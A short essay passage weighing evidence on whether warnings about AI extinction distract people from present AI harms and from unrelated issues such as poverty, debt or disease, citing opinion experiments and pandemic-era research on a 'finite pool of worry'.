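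This is good evidence that talk of extinction doesn't make people forget AI's present harms, but only indirect evidence about whether it distracts them from poverty or public debt. Someone who reads that AI might end humanity may become more suspicious of AI generally, and so worry more about biased algorithms too, but she has no similar reason to worry more about malaria. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants in their first experiment how important other social issues were, but their main results don't cover the answers. They also measured opinions right after people read a few headlines, whereas newspapers and foundations make choices over years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, likewise concludes that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

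Evidence from the pandemic is more relevant because it concerns unrelated problems. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that as people paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change but didn't worry about it less. If AI has the same effect, voters may stay just as worried about debt or disease while newspapers and parliaments spend less time on them.
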